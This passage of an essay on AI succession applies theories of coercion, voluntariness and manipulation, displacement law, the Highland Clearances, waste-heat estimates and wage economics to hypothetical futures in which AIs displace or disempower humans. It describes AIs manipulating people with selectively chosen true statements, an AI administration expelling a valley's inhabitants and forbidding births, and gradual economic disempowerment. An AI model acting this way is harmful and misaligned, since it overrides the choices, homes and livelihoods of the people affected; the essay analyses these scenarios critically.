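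Nozick's rule gives awkward results when people expect more than anyone owes them. In another of his examples, a drug dealer who normally supplies an addict for money demands one day that the addict beat somebody up instead. Nozick thinks the dealer is threatening to withhold the drugs. The handout questions this, comparing the case to a shop that suddenly raises the price of bread, which may be unfair to its customers but does not threaten them. The dispute would matter a great deal in Moravec's forecast, where people live on support from machines. After supplying free food for fifty years, the machines might announce that they will feed only people who upload. On Nozick's rule this is a threat because people expected the food and would prefer to keep getting it, whereas on a purely moral baseline it is a threat only if the machines owed them the food.

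### Wertheimer's moral test

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* set the standard for later work, uses the morally required baseline. On his test, P coerces Q if and only if two conditions hold.

1. P indicates that if Q refuses, P will make Q worse off than Q ought to be, which usually means violating Q's rights.
2. Q has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The slave's owner meets the first condition no matter how often he has beaten the slave before, and the company meets it even after clearing fifty towns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that the right baseline depends on what is at issue in the claim.

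The second condition excludes trivial threats. A threat to trample someone's flowers, for example, would not excuse him for committing murder. The condition also makes it matter that Ines has nowhere to go in (a). If the company promised evicted residents good houses in the next bay, she could reasonably refuse to upload. On Wertheimer's test, the company would then not have coerced her into uploading, but it would still throw her out of her home. The no-displacement clause therefore has to forbid the eviction itself, whether or not the threat gets anyone to agree to anything.

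Critics often reply that coercion can be justified. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be proposing only what she has a right to do, yet she seems to coerce the gunman as surely as a robber would. A bigger difficulty for the debate over succession is that we can't apply Wertheimer's test until we know what rights people have. Suppose the company owns the land under the town and the residents' leases have run out. Someone who thinks owners may always reclaim their property will see no coercion in (a), while someone who thinks families acquire a claim to a place after living there for generations will see a great deal. They could agree on all the facts and on the test, and still disagree about Ines. The tests of force that courts use also presuppose a list of rights.

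In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman (1981) objected that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that a moral baseline misses this. Ines loses her home and her choices whether or not the company was entitled to evict her. Zimmerman proposed a baseline that depends on what P is doing to Q. He imagined an employer offering a barely livable wage to a destitute person on an island. If the worker is stuck there through bad luck, the proposal is an ordinary offer, though it may be exploitative. If the employer stops anyone from building a boat, the offer is coercive, because without that interference the worker could leave and do better.

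On this view, whether the company coerces Ines in (c) depends on why she cannot get dialysis. If the nurses left for reasons unrelated to the company, it is only making an offer. If the company bought up the dialysis machines and kept replacement doctors out of the town, its offer of uploading is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion in such cases lies in the interference rather than in the offer. That seems right, but an inspector who examined only the terms of the offer would miss the interference.

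The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that an offer could be coercive even if the person making it had not caused the problem. In his example, a lecherous millionaire will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment only if she sleeps with him. A company that could easily treat Ines's kidneys but offered her only uploading would be in a similar position. But Feinberg measured coercion by how much pressure the recipient feels, so a large enough payment in (b) could also be coercive, and it is hard to believe that the company would wrong the residents by paying them more.

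### When a choice is not voluntary

Even if nobody coerces Ines in (c), it sounds strange to say that she uploads voluntarily, since she would die if she didn't. Coercion requires someone who coerces, but a choice might fail to be voluntary because of bad luck alone.

Nozick denied that bad luck could have this effect. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that limits set by nature leave our choices voluntary. A man who would like to fly to the next village but has to walk still walks voluntarily. Limits set by other people make a difference only if those people had no right to act as they did. His view can be put as a definition:

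- Q's choice is non-voluntary if and only if other people have limited Q's alternatives by acting as they had no right to act.

Nozick illustrates this with twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry. The women agree on how they rank the men, from A to Z, and the men agree on how they rank the women, from A′ to Z′. A and A′ marry. B and B′ then marry each other, though B would have preferred A′ and B′ would have preferred A. This continues down the alphabet until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five possible partners. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose as they did. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, as long as everyone whose choices put him in that position acted within their rights.

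In (c), Ines is in Z's position. Every nurse had a right to take a better job, so Ines uploads voluntarily on Nozick's definition. She also uploads voluntarily in (a) if the company had a right to evict her.

The best objection to a definition based on rights is that it cannot be used to judge how free a choice was. Under such a definition, a burglar who comes out with his hands up because armed police have lawfully surrounded the house surrenders voluntarily. The definition also makes some arguments circular. Libertarians often defend market outcomes by saying that people chose them voluntarily. If "voluntarily" only means that nobody broke the libertarian's rules, this defense shows that the rules permit the outcome but gives no reason to accept the rules. Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, argues along these lines that a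 purely rights-based notion of voluntariness is insufficient.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti starts from the options that a person has. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells her two main examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert, usually called Desert City. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she would die on the way, so she stays. Wendy lives in Wired City, which has an impassable wire fence around it. She could not leave if she tried, but she likes it there and has no wish to go. Olsaretti says that Daisy is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily, while Wendy is unfree but stays voluntarily. Her definition appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, a review of the 2004 book in which she set it out, and amounts to this:

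- Q's choice is non-voluntary if and only if Q makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, by an objective standard of what is acceptable.

Food, water and shelter are clear examples of what an acceptable alternative must include. A party guest who refuses to drink anything but champagne cannot claim that he had no choice. Olsaretti later revised the definition to refer to the alternatives Q believes she has. Colburn shows why this matters with a bank robbery. Hilda, a manager, opens the safe because she wrongly thinks the robber's gun is loaded. She has a safe alternative, but she acts non-voluntarily because she does not know about it. Another manager, Grace, wrongly thinks the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, although she would have been killed if she had refused.

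On Olsaretti's definition, Ines uploads non-voluntarily in (c), whether or not the nurses had a right to leave. Her reason for uploading does matter. She uploads because of her kidneys, whereas a neighbour with the same illness who had wanted to upload for years would be choosing voluntarily. What Ines has heard also matters. If a new dialysis unit were about to open and nobody had told her, she would be in Hilda's position and would give up her body unnecessarily.

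Colburn objects that Olsaretti's definition makes many moral choices non-voluntary. Someone who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond may jump in because doing anything else would be unacceptable, yet this seems a clear example of voluntary action. He proposes counting an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser or people whose welfare the chooser treats as her own. In a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti welcomes his point about beliefs but thinks that the moral character of the options can matter too. The economist Anthony de Jasay complains in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that acceptability comes in degrees, whereas Olsaretti's argument requires a sharp line. This makes cases near the line hard to judge, but Ines's situation is far from it.

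A more damaging objection is that requiring agreements to be voluntary in Olsaretti's sense would harm people who have no acceptable alternative. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, points out that very poor people often sign contracts because they have no acceptable alternative, and that these contracts would become unenforceable. Lenders and employers would then have good reason to avoid very poor people, who would find it harder to escape poverty. If the law refused to recognise Ines's consent because she had no acceptable alternative, she would die of kidney failure.

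Gordon Barnes, another critic, imagines a traveller lost in the desert who meets someone willing to lead him out. The traveller has to accept, but the guide does him no injustice. Olsaretti replied that it would be different if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages, because those terms would help to force the traveller's choice. Bornschein doubts this, since the guide did not get the traveller lost. But Olsaretti's distinction does seem relevant to the town. A doctor who uploaded Ines to save her life would be like the first guide, while the company, which wants her house in return, is more like the guide who demands ten years' work.

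So a person who chooses non-voluntarily needed a better alternative, but it doesn't follow that whoever made the offer did wrong or that anyone should forbid it. Whether anyone owed her a better alternative is a separate question, which in markets leads to old disputes such as the one over Locke's proviso that people who take land must leave enough for others.

### Persuasion by a far more capable mind

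In (d), Ines has a home, a hospital and every opportunity to refuse. If something is wrong, it is probably manipulation, which philosophers usually distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion. They disagree on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several approaches, and an AI that never lies would be less likely to count as manipulative under some of them than under others.

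One approach treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or making someone feel guilty, which a patient and friendly AI could avoid. Another treats it as trickery, which can involve more than lies. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator can also give people unsuitable emotions or get them to pay too much attention to something unimportant. True statements can do both. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of people survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. An AI that knew Ines well could give her a distorted picture of her life using only true statements, by choosing which facts to mention, what order to put them in, and which evening to raise the subject.

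A third approach treats manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser and two colleagues define it as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The usual objection is that nagging is manipulative but obvious. A very capable AI raises the opposite problem, that the definition may be too broad. Ines knows that the AI is trying to persuade her, but she may be unable to understand how. If that counts as manipulation, a sufficiently clever mind could hardly talk to us without manipulating us, and even a good doctor would risk manipulating any patient who could not follow how the advice worked.

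The philosopher Michael Klenk's account avoids this result. He argues that a manipulator is careless about whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. An AI that says whatever will get Ines to sign is manipulating her, while one that tries to show her what is good and bad about uploading is not. This seems the most convincing of the four approaches for truthful persuasion, but it is hard to apply, because both AIs might say the same things to her, and a reader could not tell from a transcript why either chose its words.

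It might be easier to find out what else the AI could have persuaded Ines of. Suppose it could just as easily have convinced her to stay human by choosing different true statements. We would then learn from her agreement what the AI wanted, but almost nothing about whether uploading was good for her. One safeguard would be to have an equally capable AI argue for staying, much as courts give each side a lawyer. If she heard both and still wanted to upload, it would be hard to say that either had simply steered her. The same safeguard would suit the imaginary AI that persuades humanity to stop having children.

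Residents may also want a right to end the conversation, because an AI that never got tired could keep arguing with them for years. Someone who keeps giving sound arguments to a person who has asked them to stop is going too far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though this does not seem to be manipulation.

### Which account each camp would choose

The table applies each account to Ines.

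| Account | (a) Eviction | (b) Payment | (c) Closed hospital | (d) Truthful persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick on coercion | Coercion | No coercion | No coercion | No coercion |
| Wertheimer | Coercion, if Ines has a right to stay | No coercion | No coercion, unless the company owes her treatment | No coercion |
| Zimmerman | Coercion | No coercion | Coercion only if the company is keeping treatment from her | No coercion |
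| Nozick on voluntary choice | Not voluntary, if the company had no right to evict her | Voluntary | Voluntary, if the staff had a right to leave | Voluntary |
| Olsaretti | Not voluntary | Voluntary | Not voluntary | Voluntary, if she believes she could live decently by staying |
| Accounts of manipulation | No manipulation | No manipulation | No manipulation | Depends on the account and on how the AI chose its words |

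A successionist who expects AIs to gain power through trade would be comfortable with Nozick's account of voluntary choice. Barnett's peaceful disempowerment fits that account well because it is meant to happen lawfully. Thousands of people could each exercise their rights until a town was empty, and on Nozick's account the last residents to upload would do so as voluntarily as Z and Z′ marry in his example. A humanist would prefer Olsaretti's account, on which the last residents' choices are non-voluntary even if nobody broke a rule. Humanists also have reason to favour a broad definition of manipulation, because they expect to be the less capable party in conversations with AIs.

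Neither camp can be entirely happy with the account of coercion it prefers. Many successionists object to humans treating AIs as slaves. Suppose an owner tells an AI to work or be deleted. Owners delete AIs all the time, so on the expected baseline this is an offer, as it was in the case of the slave and the beatings. And if the law gives owners a right to delete their AIs, a successionist who takes rights to mean legal rights must say that the AI works voluntarily. To explain why this is wrong, successionists need a moral baseline or something like Olsaretti's definition, and either would also give humans stronger grounds for complaint.

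Olsaretti's definition creates a difficulty for humanists when it is applied to people who refuse to upload. One of Ines's neighbours might dislike the town and stay human only because he agrees with Pigliucci that uploading is suicide. He is in the same position as Daisy, who stays in Desert City because leaving would kill her, so by Olsaretti's definition he stays human non-voluntarily. A humanist will still want others to respect his decision. The continuation clause requires this, since it depends only on what he wishes, however few alternatives he had.

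The camps could perhaps settle on Wertheimer's test if they took the rights it requires from the shared minimum. They would not have to agree about all of morality or about who owned the land under the town. Anyone who proposed to take a person's home, body or way of life if she refused to upload would be threatening her, even if the lease had run out and the same thing had happened in fifty other towns. The test does not cover truthful manipulation, which would need its own rule.

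That would settle (a) and (b) but leave (c) open. If the continuation clause entitles Ines to dialysis, then whoever owes it to her and offers only uploading is coercing her, because they propose to leave her worse off than she ought to be. If it doesn't, she is unlucky but not coerced. Humanists would insist that the clause entitles her to dialysis, and a successionist who agreed would be accepting that someone must pay for a hospital in a town that most people have left.

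## Forced displacement without killing

International courts have decided whether people who left their homes were forced out or chose to go. Their rulings and the underlying treaties give the no-displacement clause a more exact meaning than the word "forced" does alone.

### Forcible transfer and genuine choice

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime against humanity to force civilians out of an area, either across a border (deportation) or within a country (forcible transfer). Besides what the defendant knew, a prosecutor must show four things.

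1. Somebody displaced people by expulsion or other coercive acts.
2. Those people were lawfully present in the area they had to leave.
3. International law gave no ground for moving them.
4. The displacement was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which a state or organisation had a policy of carrying out.

An organised campaign of removals can count as an "attack" even if no soldiers are involved. This is explicit in the Elements of Crimes, a companion document that sets out what the court must find before it convicts. Britain reproduced it in *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2004* (2004). The AI administration that carried forty thousand people out of a river valley would therefore have committed the crime unless it had a lawful ground, even though it injured nobody. The court tries only human beings, so the defendants would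 have to be the people behind the AI.

Judges still convict people of forcibly displacing civilians. According to *ICC*, a trial report by the news site JusticeInfo, the International Criminal Court found Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, guilty on 28 counts, including the forcible transfer of Muslim civilians.

A note to the Elements, printed in the earlier *International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2001* (2001), explains that "forcibly" covers threats as well as physical force, and coercion through fear of violence, detention, psychological oppression or abuse of power. It also covers "taking advantage of a coercive environment". A company that tells a town's residents to leave by spring or have their homes bulldozed is already using force in this sense. But the crime covers only removal from a place, so compulsory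 uploading would have to count as another crime, such as murder or an inhumane act that seriously injures the body.

The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the wars in the former Yugoslavia, developed the test in most detail. In the 2003 case of Milorad Krnojelac, who had run a prison camp in Bosnia, its appeal judges held that the ban protects people's wish to live "in their communities and homes without outside interference", and that guilt depends on the forced uprooting, wherever the victims end up. *Forcible displacement*, a digest from the IRMCT, the court that took over the tribunal's remaining work, reproduces the central passage. Under this ruling, the valley's inhabitants would have the same complaint whether the administration sent them to tents or comfortable apartments.

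Milomir Stakić was the leading civilian official in Prijedor, a Bosnian district from which the Serb authorities drove out non-Serbs in 1992. On appeal he argued that many people had left voluntarily, that some had asked to go, and that international aid organisations had helped to transport them. The judges rejected this defence in 2006. They held that people may consent to their removal, or even request it, but that the consent has to be real in the circumstances, because "it is the absence of genuine choice that makes displacement unlawful". The atmosphere in Prijedor was so threatening that nobody who left could be said to have chosen to give up their home.

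The judges added that a perpetrator need not intend the removal to be permanent. They accepted that authorities may sometimes move people for their own safety, but not when the danger comes from the accused's own unlawful activity. For example, forces that unlawfully shell a town cannot defend busing its residents out by saying it was for their safety.

This test is closer to Olsaretti's account of voluntary choice than to Nozick's, because it depends on what options people really had. But the crime also requires a link between the accused's conduct and the victims having to leave, according to an International Criminal Court ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which compiles case law for prosecutors. When Ines's hospital closes because the nurses found better jobs, nobody has forcibly transferred her. Even if a company profits from the closure, a court would be unlikely to extend the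 words about taking advantage of a coercive environment to a shortage of nurses. In the Yugoslav cases, armed men had made the environment coercive, and judges have to interpret crimes against humanity strictly.

### Consent before anyone moves

The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) set a higher standard. Article 10 forbids forcibly removing indigenous peoples from their lands. Any relocation requires their "free, prior and informed consent", an agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return.

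A prosecutor has to prove after a displacement that people had no genuine choice, whereas Article 10 requires whoever wants the land to get the residents' agreement first. Silence counts as refusal, and a company could not build now and compensate later. The requirement that consent be informed would matter a great deal in a negotiation with an AI, which might know far better than the residents what their land will soon be worth.

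Article 10 also lacks the exception for useful projects found in ordinary property law. Summers explains in *Property Rights and the Protection of Subsistence in Article 1(2)* that the European, American and African human rights systems all let governments take property for a public purpose if the law allows it, the measure is proportionate and the owner is compensated. If the no-displacement clause had the same exception, an AI government could displace people to build a data centre by declaring it a public purpose, and the declaration might be sincere if AIs counted as members of the public.

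But the Declaration is not a binding treaty, and it requires the consent of a people, given through its own representative institutions, so a council could agree to a move on behalf of families who want to stay. The no-displacement clause protects humans individually, so a majority could not give up a neighbour's home. Taken literally, this would let one household block a railway. Few governments would accept that, and successionists would have reason to resent it. One workable compromise would allow compulsory purchase of single plots, with a comparable home provided nearby, but require every resident's consent to clear a whole community.

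### Destroying a people without violence

The law of genocide also covers acts that can be committed without weapons. Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention, whose list the Rome Statute repeats, includes (c) deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy a group physically and (d) imposing measures intended to prevent births within it. The valley administration committed the act in (d) when it forbade the people it had displaced from having children.

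The administration probably did not commit genocide, because the crime requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The inhabitants of a valley may not be such a group. Even if they were, the administration wanted land for its machines and would have treated any other inhabitants the same way. This leaves a large gap in how the law would cover advanced AI. Someone who hated humans might meet the intent requirement, but the more common worry about advanced AI is that it would want what humans are using.

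Article 1(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, reads, "In no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." The provision does not mention intent. The companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights contains the same sentence. The word "own" also matters, because people who live on rations from machines may be well fed but no longer have their own means of subsistence.

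The sentence has had little effect in practice. Summers explains that the right belongs to peoples, so one person's loss of property does not in itself breach it, and that there is no agreed definition of a people. The committee that supervises the covenant refuses to hear individual complaints under Article 1, and one legal scholar has called the right to resources a "forgotten right". Still, governments have signed a rule against taking away what a population lives on, and the rule has no exception for takers who mean no harm.

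### The Highland Clearances

Landowners in the Scottish Highlands evicted many thousands of tenants between the late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, before any of these rules existed, often to make room for sheep. The best-known evictions took place on the Sutherland estate between 1807 and 1821. Most tenants there had yearly tenancies or no written lease. The estate's agents gave them notice, obtained court orders, and sent men to pull down or burn the houses so that nobody could move back in. Many families received small plots on the coast, where the estate expected them to take up fishing. Patrick Sellar, one of the agents, stood trial in 1816 over deaths that followed evictions in Strathnaver, and the jury acquitted him.

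The Clearances are a good test of the no-displacement clause because the landowners had legal title. Many Highlanders believed that families who had lived on clan land for generations had a right to stay there, called *dùthchas* in Gaelic, but the Scottish courts did not enforce it.

A modern prosecutor could easily prove coercion but would find it harder to prove that the tenants were "lawfully present", since a landlord's lawyer would reply that they lost any right to be there when their tenancies ended. In its 2010 Popović judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal read these words generously and declined to equate them with legal residence. But that case concerned armed expulsion, and it is hard to say how the judges would have treated a landlord with a valid court order. Article 10 of the Declaration fits the tenants' complaint much better, and Article 26 recognises rights to land through traditional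 occupation, which is close to *dùthchas*. To rely on either, the Highlanders would have to count as an indigenous people, which is disputed.

If the no-displacement clause protected people only on land they owned, anyone rich enough could get around it. The AI administration could buy the valley from its landlords, let the leases run out, and send in the same machines. Displacement would most likely happen this way in a future where AIs gain wealth peacefully and property law stays in force.

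Defenders of the Clearances argued that sheep made better use of the hills and that a growing population on poor soil would eventually starve. Potato blight did bring famine to the Highlands in 1846, although it was worst where people were crowded onto small plots and had little else to eat. Successionists can similarly argue that machines would make better use of land than people do. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the people living there should bear the loss.

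Parliament eventually protected small tenants in the Highlands through the Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act of 1886. They could stay as long as they paid a fair rent and kept to the conditions of their tenancy, and they could pass the holding on to their heirs. Landlords kept their title but could no longer clear the land at will. The no-displacement clause needs a similar rule, so that people can't be removed from where they live just because the land changes owners or its owner changes plans. Owners would then get less for land with people on it, and some land would stay in uses that earn very little.

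### Making a place unliveable

Making living conditions intolerable can also force people to leave their homes. The Case Matrix Network lists such conditions among the kinds of evidence that a perpetrator meant to make people flee. In the case of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik, which the IRMCT digest also covers, the appeal judges agreed that displacement had resulted from "severe living conditions" that the Serb authorities and forces created.

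Those authorities wanted people to leave, but waste heat from machines could force people out even if nobody intended it. Nearly all the energy machines use becomes heat, even if it comes from a clean source such as nuclear fusion. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, studied how this heat would affect a planet whose energy use kept growing, and their figures allow a rough calculation.

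- Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre. Spread over the whole globe, day and night, this averages 340. The planet reflects about 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 238.
- The Earth's surface is 5.1×10¹⁴ square metres, so it absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts in total.
- Humans used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 2×10¹³ watts.
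- One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1.2×10¹⁵ watts, which is 60 times present use.

If energy use grows at a yearly rate *g*, it takes ln 60 / ln(1 + *g*) years to grow sixtyfold. At 2.5 per cent, slightly faster than the average since 1800, that is about 165 years. At 30 per cent, a rate economists often use to define explosive growth from AI, it is about 16 years.

Balbi and Lingam also give a formula for the warming. Waste heat equal to a fraction *x* of absorbed sunlight multiplies the Earth's average temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero, by the fourth root of 1 + *x*. The table applies the formula to three levels of waste heat.

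| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2.5% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 165 | 16 |
| 10% | 7 °C | 260 | 24 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 280 | 27 |

The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out further changes in the climate. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre it predicts 0.36 degrees, while detailed simulations of industrial regions gave 0.44 to 0.54. If the same gap held at the 1 per cent mark, the warming there would be about one degree.

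The Earth would still be liveable with one degree of warming, but this would add to greenhouse warming, and at 30 per cent growth people would have very little time after noticing it. Research that Balbi and Lingam cite suggests that a rapid rise of about 6 degrees could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. A rise of 12 degrees could make large parts of the planet too hot for humans. The economy would pass the 6-degree level less than ten years after the 1 per cent mark, and the 12-degree level only a few years later.

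Energy use may not grow like this. Balbi and Lingam model growth of only 1 to 3 per cent, and nobody has seen the world economy grow by 30 per cent in a single year, let alone for 27 years. Solar power would also add less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, solar panels add 30 per cent as much heat as a nuclear plant of the same output, but at 30 per cent growth that would delay the 1 per cent mark by less than five years. Real panels waste much of the light they catch, so the delay would be shorter. Panels that converted a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would also need an area of land at least the size of Russia to produce 1.2×10¹⁵ watts. Machines in space could avoid both the heat and the land use, so AIs could avoid causing this displacement by moving there.

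Suppose the AIs stay and heat from their computers forces people to abandon the tropics. Criminal law would give these people little help, because nobody has threatened them or entered their land, the heat is not an attack directed against civilians, and nobody intends to destroy a group. The rule from Stakić's case, that people who cause a crisis cannot use it to justify an evacuation, applied to a crisis caused by unlawful activity, but running computers is lawful. The covenants' sentence on subsistence comes closer to applying, because farmers whose fields have become too hot have lost their means of subsistence.

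Article 8 of the Declaration has more useful wording. It requires states to prevent and redress any action with the "aim or effect" of dispossessing indigenous peoples of their lands. With the same words, the no-displacement clause would cover waste heat whether or not anyone wanted people to leave. Barnett has little reason to object, since he already excludes an overheated atmosphere from his peaceful disempowerment. But the rule would be difficult to apply to individual producers. If ten thousand companies each produced an equal share of the heat, each could truthfully say that people would have had to leave even without its contribution. A limit on total heat, with each producer entitled to a share, would work better.

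A successionist could fairly point out that humans already break such a rule. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, slightly more than the 2.4 that machines would add at the 1 per cent mark, and rising seas are already driving people from low-lying coasts. Humans would have to accept a rule about effects themselves if they wanted AIs to accept it.

### Land, social roles and political control

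The people in these examples lose places to live. Critics of succession often use "displacement" more broadly, to include losing one's role in society or humanity's control over its own future.

Land is the easiest of these for the clause to cover. The law already protects people's homes, and a court can find out whether a family still lives in its valley. The clause would have to go further than the Rome Statute by protecting occupants from owners and covering effects as well as aims, but the 1886 Act and Article 8 offer models for both.

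A social role is harder to protect, because it depends on what other people want. Suppose a village doctor loses all her patients to an AI that makes better diagnoses. She has lost her place in the community, and perhaps much of the meaning of her life. Restoring that place would require forcing the patients to return, and they have a right to choose their doctor. A ban on humans practising medicine would be different, as would an order from the valley administration forbidding farmers to farm. Article 20 of the Declaration protects indigenous peoples' freedom to engage in their traditional and other economic activities, and the no-displacement clause could do the same for everyone. The clause's reference to a "way of life" would then mean that nobody may forbid people to live as they do, but it would not guarantee that anyone will need or pay for what they produce. Nor would it protect a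 worker who loses her income or a tenant who can no longer afford the rent.

Political control is partly a matter of self-government. The Declaration gives indigenous peoples autonomy in their internal and local affairs, and the clause could plausibly stop AIs from seizing a town's council or abolishing its schools. It could not guarantee that humans will continue to control the world as a whole, because supporters of control succession want to change that and could not sign a clause that forbade the change. An electorate that voted to hand decisions to AI would also not have been forced to do so.

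This limit could also weaken the protection of land. The crofters got security of tenure after several years of rent strikes and land occupations, not because landowners had changed their minds. Parliament gave many Highland tenants the vote in 1884, they used it to elect their own members of Parliament in 1885, and the Act passed in 1886.

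## Losing a livelihood to competitors who break no rule

More productive rivals can outcompete a family without violating any recognised right. The family's wages fall, its rent rises and its savings run out, until it loses its home and its food. It may have nobody to accuse, unlike the tenants cleared from the Highlands, who knew that their landlords had evicted them. Barnett and other successionists who rely on trade rule out theft and murder, but that does not rule out outcompeting people in this way.

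*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to almost everyone. The term means the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Shops stock what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money only because somebody finds their work useful. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. That income could end without any AI plotting against anyone, because a company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster software will undersell one that doesn't. Competing governments will face the same pressure to automate their armies and civil services.

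Many of the aristocrats in Barnett's comparison suffered only relative disempowerment, because they lost their dominance without becoming poor. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is richer than ever. If land and energy were as easy to copy as software, people could easily lose their dominance and still meet their basic needs.

### Why wages could fall below the cost of living

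A machine that can do a job limits what the job pays. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calculates this limit for an economy in which computing power can do every kind of valuable work. In the long run, a worker earns at most *A* × *CEU*, where *CEU* is the computing power needed to do the most demanding task the worker performs and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power adds to the economy. If software can do a bookkeeper's daily work with three dollars' worth of computing, no employer has a reason to pay a bookkeeper more than three dollars a day.

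People may keep doing some work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance. Restrepo calls this work supplementary because the economy can keep growing without more of it. Its pay is still capped by the cost of the computing that could replace it, since companies would automate the work if it paid more than that. They leave it to humans because so many people are available to do it that wages are low.

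Labour's share of national income then falls towards zero, but Restrepo argues that workers' total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work there as they used to. If the AI economy paid them less than they could earn in the zone, moving some of them there would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already produces as much as it can. Individual workers can still lose, since the result applies only to total wages.

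The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone have to compete for them with the much richer economy outside, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI should help expand the supply of both. He also shows that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. Humanity as a whole would therefore gain as long as humans owned the land, though landlords could gain while their tenants lost everything.

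The economist Anton Korinek is more pessimistic about wages in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*. For most of history land was scarce, and an extra worker produced barely enough to feed himself. Industry made workers scarce instead, which helped raise living standards in rich countries about twentyfold. Machines that can do human work would make labour abundant again. In one of Korinek's simulations, wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks and then collapse, so a long period of rising pay would not show that workers were safe. He also thinks wages will fall faster than the price of energy, which food production uses in large amounts.

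People may lose their livelihoods to AIs even if they are better at the work. In a model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), humans keep their advantage at individual tasks, but AIs become better at coordinating. Very large AI firms can then undercut human employers and drive them out of business, and wages fall to whatever workers could get without those employers. Workers with a plot of land or a decent pension can live on that, but many have neither.

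Economists sometimes answer such fears by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI can write a report or plan a delivery route in one minute, while Dana needs one hour for a report and ten hours for a route. In ten hours, Dana could plan one route herself, or write ten reports and trade them to the AI for ten routes. But the AI could write those ten reports itself in ten minutes, so it won't pay her more for the whole day than ten minutes of its own time is worth. If that buys less than a day's food, Dana can't live on her earnings, even though she is better off trading than working alone.

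The principle also compares trading with AIs to trading with nobody, not to the job Dana had last year. If she owned a field, she could at least grow her own food. Without one, she would have almost nothing if she traded with nobody, so trading with AIs could make her better off than that and still not give her enough to live on.

### When machines can pay more for the land

Low wages would matter less if food and housing became cheap. Kulveit and colleagues expect some things to become very cheap, such as entertainment in virtual worlds. Land, energy and raw materials are less likely to, because AIs would need them too. A person might then have unlimited films to watch but be unable to afford heating.

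The price of land can rise without any hostility. For example, a field's wheat might feed twelve people, each of whom can pay at most 300 dollars a year for bread. Even if seed and machinery cost nothing, a farmer cannot offer the landowner more than 3,600 dollars in annual rent. An AI company that expects to earn 10,000 dollars a year from solar panels on the same field can offer more. A landowner who accepts is making an ordinary business decision, and the twelve people could keep the field in wheat only if they had more money.

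If the AI company works for human customers, some people still benefit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a later stage in which AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. These systems might, for example, build computers in order to build more computers. Some years before that paper, Korinek warned that this process could end with superintelligent entities taking so much of the world's scarce resources that the vast majority of humans fell below subsistence, as UVA Darden's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents* reports.

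There is little sign of this yet. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent. The price of a typical American house still buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell thinks the resource owners' share may stay low for a long time but would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. How much time people have therefore depends on how fast the machine economy grows, as it does with waste heat.

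### How long savings would last

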